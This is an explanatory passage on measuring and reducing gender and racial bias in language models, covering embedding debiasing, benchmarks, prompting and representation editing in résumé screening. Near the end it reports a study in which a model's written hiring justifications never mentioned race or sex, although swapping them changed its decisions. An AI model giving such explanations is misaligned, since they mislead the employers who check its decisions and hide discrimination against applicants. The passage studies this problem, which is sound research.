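During training, a developer can add loss terms or change the text. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps words such as "he" and "she" in a body of text, then trains the model further on the result. In preference training, now the more familiar approach, people compare answers and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. Unlike a fairness constraint, this need not involve measuring a gap between groups. A rater who reads one answer about one applicant can object to an insult, but cannot see whether another name would have changed the decision.

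At the output, a developer can block unacceptable answers, reweight words or add an instruction not to discriminate. Self-Debias, a reweighting method, prompts the model to write discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made more likely.

To use adversarial training in translation, Fleisig and Fellbaum had to infer gender from the text because they had no recorded group labels for their adversary. They used either the text's pronouns or the position of the encoded sentence along a "gender direction". The second version narrowed the WinoMT gap between men and women from 18.8 points to 2.7 in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. The gap between stereotyped and reversed roles, such as a male and a female doctor, fell from 15.3 points to 9.0 in French but rose from 1.5 to 7.3 in German, so narrowing one gap can widen another, as it can with tabular data.

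A translation has to keep a female doctor female, so ignoring gender altogether would be the wrong aim. The corrected German model preserved the person's gender in 72.7% of the test sentences, up from 53.7%.

### Gender that survives in word vectors

Early language systems represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. One influential method for reducing gender bias took each gender-neutral word's vector and subtracted the part along the direction from "she" to "he". Another trained new vectors with extra loss terms that pushed gender information into a single coordinate, which users could then discard.

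In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether word embeddings still contained gender information after debiasing. They grouped the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Gender direction removed: before → after | Extra loss terms: ordinary → corrected |
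|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Subtracting the gender direction from word embeddings leaves most similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Researchers usually measured success along the same direction they had subtracted, so they could not detect the associations that remained.

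These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary words, since Gonen and Goldberg chose the most gendered ones. Elazar and Goldberg found the same failure with adversarial training.

### Internal scores and behaviour in use

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether lowering a model's WEAT score also makes the systems built on it treat people more equally. They made word vectors more or less biased by changing either the training text or the finished vectors, then used them to build systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they compared WEAT scores with gaps in precision and true positive rates.

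No relationship held across all the tests. For pronouns, the two kinds of measure rose and fell together when the vectors came from word2vec, but not when they came from fastText, which builds words out of smaller pieces. For English hate speech, the relationship with the gap in true positive rates was positive when the researchers altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text. Before any correction, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but switching to word2vec reversed the gap, making it 4 points lower.

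An existing Spanish translation of WEAT used nouns for science and art that were almost all grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *novela*. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the score reflected grammatical gender as well as stereotype. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms. They also replaced names such as Amy, which is uncommon in Spanish and suggests a higher social class. Even with these changes, lower scores did not reliably go with smaller gaps.

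### Gains on one test and losses on another

Meade and colleagues compared five corrections on SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They used four models that are small by current standards, including BERT and GPT-2. The results for INLP on BERT show how uneven a correction can be:

| Test | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (0 is unbiased) | 0.62 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.46 |
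| StereoSet (50% is unbiased) | 60.3% → 57.3% | 57.0% → 57.3% | 59.7% → 60.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs (50% is unbiased) | 57.3% → 51.2% | 62.3% → 68.0% | 62.9% → 61.0% |

INLP reduced gender bias on all three tests but did not reduce racial bias on any of them. For gender bias in BERT, counterfactual data augmentation slightly improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores but worsened the SEAT score from 0.62 to 0.72.

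Small samples explain some of this, as they did with German Credit. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so a score near 63% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

Other gains came with worse performance. On GPT-2, SentenceDebias cut the StereoSet gender score from 62.7% to 56.1%, the largest improvement of the five, but raised perplexity from 30 to 65. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so the corrected model was much worse at predicting text. Part of its better score may reflect answers closer to random.

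Self-Debias was the most consistent method. It improved every score for BERT and GPT-2 on the two tests that applied to it, and raised GPT-2's perplexity only to 32. It changes a model's output but not its representations, so SEAT did not apply, and the method cannot help a developer who wants to train a classifier on those representations.

### What fine-tuning overwrites and prompting keeps

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a bias correction made before fine-tuning survives it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify occupations from biographies without pronouns and to detect toxic comments.

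SentenceDebias lowered RoBERTa's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she", but it barely changed the gender gaps in a classifier fine-tuned from the model to identify occupations from biographies. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she". A classifier trained without pre-training had a similar pattern of gaps, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupations. Most of the variation in the gaps followed the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data.

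Steed and colleagues rebalanced those data by removing biographies until the pronouns were more even, but the gaps stayed almost the same. Equal counts do not change the other words in the biographies, which can still act as proxies for gender.

Bias corrections sometimes survive fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues cite Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), who found that an intermediate round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias can help in later tasks. The difference may be that this round trains the model on a task similar to the later ones, while SentenceDebias only edits the model's representations.

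Most people now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that bias carries over much more in this case. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. In four models, the two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.94.

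That correlation describes the pattern of bias, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average difference from 22.0 points to 9.9, but the same occupations still leaned the same way. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, also reduced the average difference, from 40.9 points to 34.1 in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B, and left the pattern nearly intact.

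### Telling a model not to discriminate

An instruction costs almost nothing and works on a model that the user cannot retrain. Sivakumar and colleagues compared several on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy covers only the sentences with a correct answer, and the bias score is the average difference between male and female pronouns:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.9% | 27.8 points |
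| Request to avoid bias | 94.2% | 25.8 |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 94.0% | 29.0 |
| Answer with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 90.3% | 5.7 |
| State that most people in each occupation are of the less expected sex | 96.0% | 9.3 |
| State that all of them are | 87.9% | 18.1 |

A plain request reduced the bias only a little, and asking for an explanation increased it slightly. Placeholders reduced it most but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. The last two prompts pushed the model in the opposite direction and overcorrected, so occupations that had leaned male now tended to lean female. They also require the user to know the stereotype in advance and to tell the model something untrue.

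The same prompts had different effects in other models. With placeholders, the correlation with the original pattern of bias fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three. Stating that everyone was of the less expected sex reversed the pattern in three models but barely changed it in Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better. However, Llama 3 70B had the highest reasoning score of the four and responded less to placeholders than Llama 3 8B, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

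### Models that pass direct questions

Preference training has made open prejudice rare in answers to direct questions. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people link groups with ideas.

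The model receives two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words about careers and families. It has to write one of the names after each word. One way to score the result is

share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If Ben gets five of seven career words and Julia gets six of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.57. This is the gap between the share of career words that go to Ben (5/7) and the share of family words that go to him (1/7).

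Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". *Black* and *white* also have meanings unrelated to people, which may inflate that result, but the models also linked science with boys, a pairing without that ambiguity. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast between answers to direct questions and associations in newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

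The task has no right answer and forces a choice, so a model may fall back on which words usually occur together. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions, asking models to write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The association scores predicted such decisions better than measures based on the models' internal vectors did. But the decisions were less biased than the associations, and the researchers had designed the decision tasks to match the stereotypes, so the results do not show how often such choices arise in ordinary use.

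Newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test with and without it:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
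| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference in the others. The comparisons are not equivalent, because the OpenAI row covers two different models and Llama was only told to think step by step. The test also covered 15 stereotypes chosen because earlier models had shown them consistently, so the scores probably overstate the average bias.

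Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near unpleasant words. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in the same way. The most likely explanation is that reasoning lets some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in training but leaves the underlying associations in place. If so, the benefit depends on whether the model treats a task as one where stereotypes matter.

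### Hiring decisions with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how the results of a bias test change when its prompts look more like a recruiter's. They used real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

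With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models they tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page:

- With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.
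- When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.
- Across all the settings, average gaps reached 12 points. With individual instructions, they reached 15.

The instruction worked on one population of prompts but not on another because of distribution shift, much as the age correction from the general hospital units failed in the cardiac units.

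The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not change this. GPT-4 had shown the opposite bias when Bai and colleagues made it divide two jobs between two people. The models and tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a correction that always favours the same group is risky. Prompting the model to favour Black applicants to offset a stereotype would have widened the gap in these interview decisions.

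Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the model's internal representations:

1. Run the model on artificial prompts that differ in race or sex, and average the representations for each group at every layer.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescale it, and call the resulting direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. In use, move every representation v to that midpoint:

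v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. If the groups' average positions are 3 and −1, then the midpoint b is 1, and every résumé, including one at 2.5, moves to 1. LEACE makes a similar edit, but moves every résumé to the average of all the data instead of the midpoint between the groups.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network (Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, versus Georgetown and Emory). The edit transferred to résumés even though its directions came from artificial prompts that contained none. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two smaller models cut bias by about half and generalised poorly between prompt templates.

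Gonen and Goldberg's warning still stands despite this success. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and did not report whether a new classifier could still detect race from the edited representations. The representations may still contain information about race that did not affect these decisions but would affect another task.

Side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, the edit also changed the share of people who got an interview, which fell from 39.7% to 32.9% with Mistral and rose from 53.5% to 67.0% with Gemma.

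Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot fully explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally sized groups by raising the less favoured one lifts the average by only 6 points. Closing an equal gap between the sexes would bring the total to 12 points, but the observed rise was 13.5, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer would have to adjust the selection standard after the edit and then recheck the gap.

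### What is new compared with tables of data

A language model, unlike a logistic regression, can justify its decision, but the justification can mislead. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model called a Black woman's government experience transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected a white man with the same résumé, partly because his experience was in government and the military. An employer checking the explanations for discrimination would find nothing wrong with either one.

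With a language model, control is also split between the developer and the user. A bank that trains its own model on a table decides which columns the model receives. A language model's developer can edit its representations but does not know what prompts people will write, while an employer who rents access can usually change only the prompt. Defrance and colleagues call the mistake of assuming that a correction suits every context the "portability trap". A language model's users create a new context whenever they rewrite a prompt. For example, combining three companies, four instructions, two answer formats and an optional top-10% rule gives 48 versions of one hiring task.

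Testing can be easier, because an employer can put its own finished prompt through the résumé test without knowing who would have done the job well. If the decision changes with the name for 10% of résumés, the gap measured on n résumés has a standard error of about √(0.10/n). That is 3 percentage points with 111 résumés, the number Karvonen and Marks used, and 1 point with 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes a fuller experiment, borrowed from research on human recruiters, to find out which parts of a profile a model weighs and whether those weights differ between groups.

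Changing the name is nearly the same check that Besse and colleagues ran on the census data, where they switched only the recorded sex. Their models passed, although men and women still received positive predictions at very different rates. A language model could likewise treat Ben and Julia identically and still reject more women because it marks down applicants with career breaks. To detect this, the employer has to compare men's and women's interview rates among its actual applicants, then decide whether a career break is relevant to the job.
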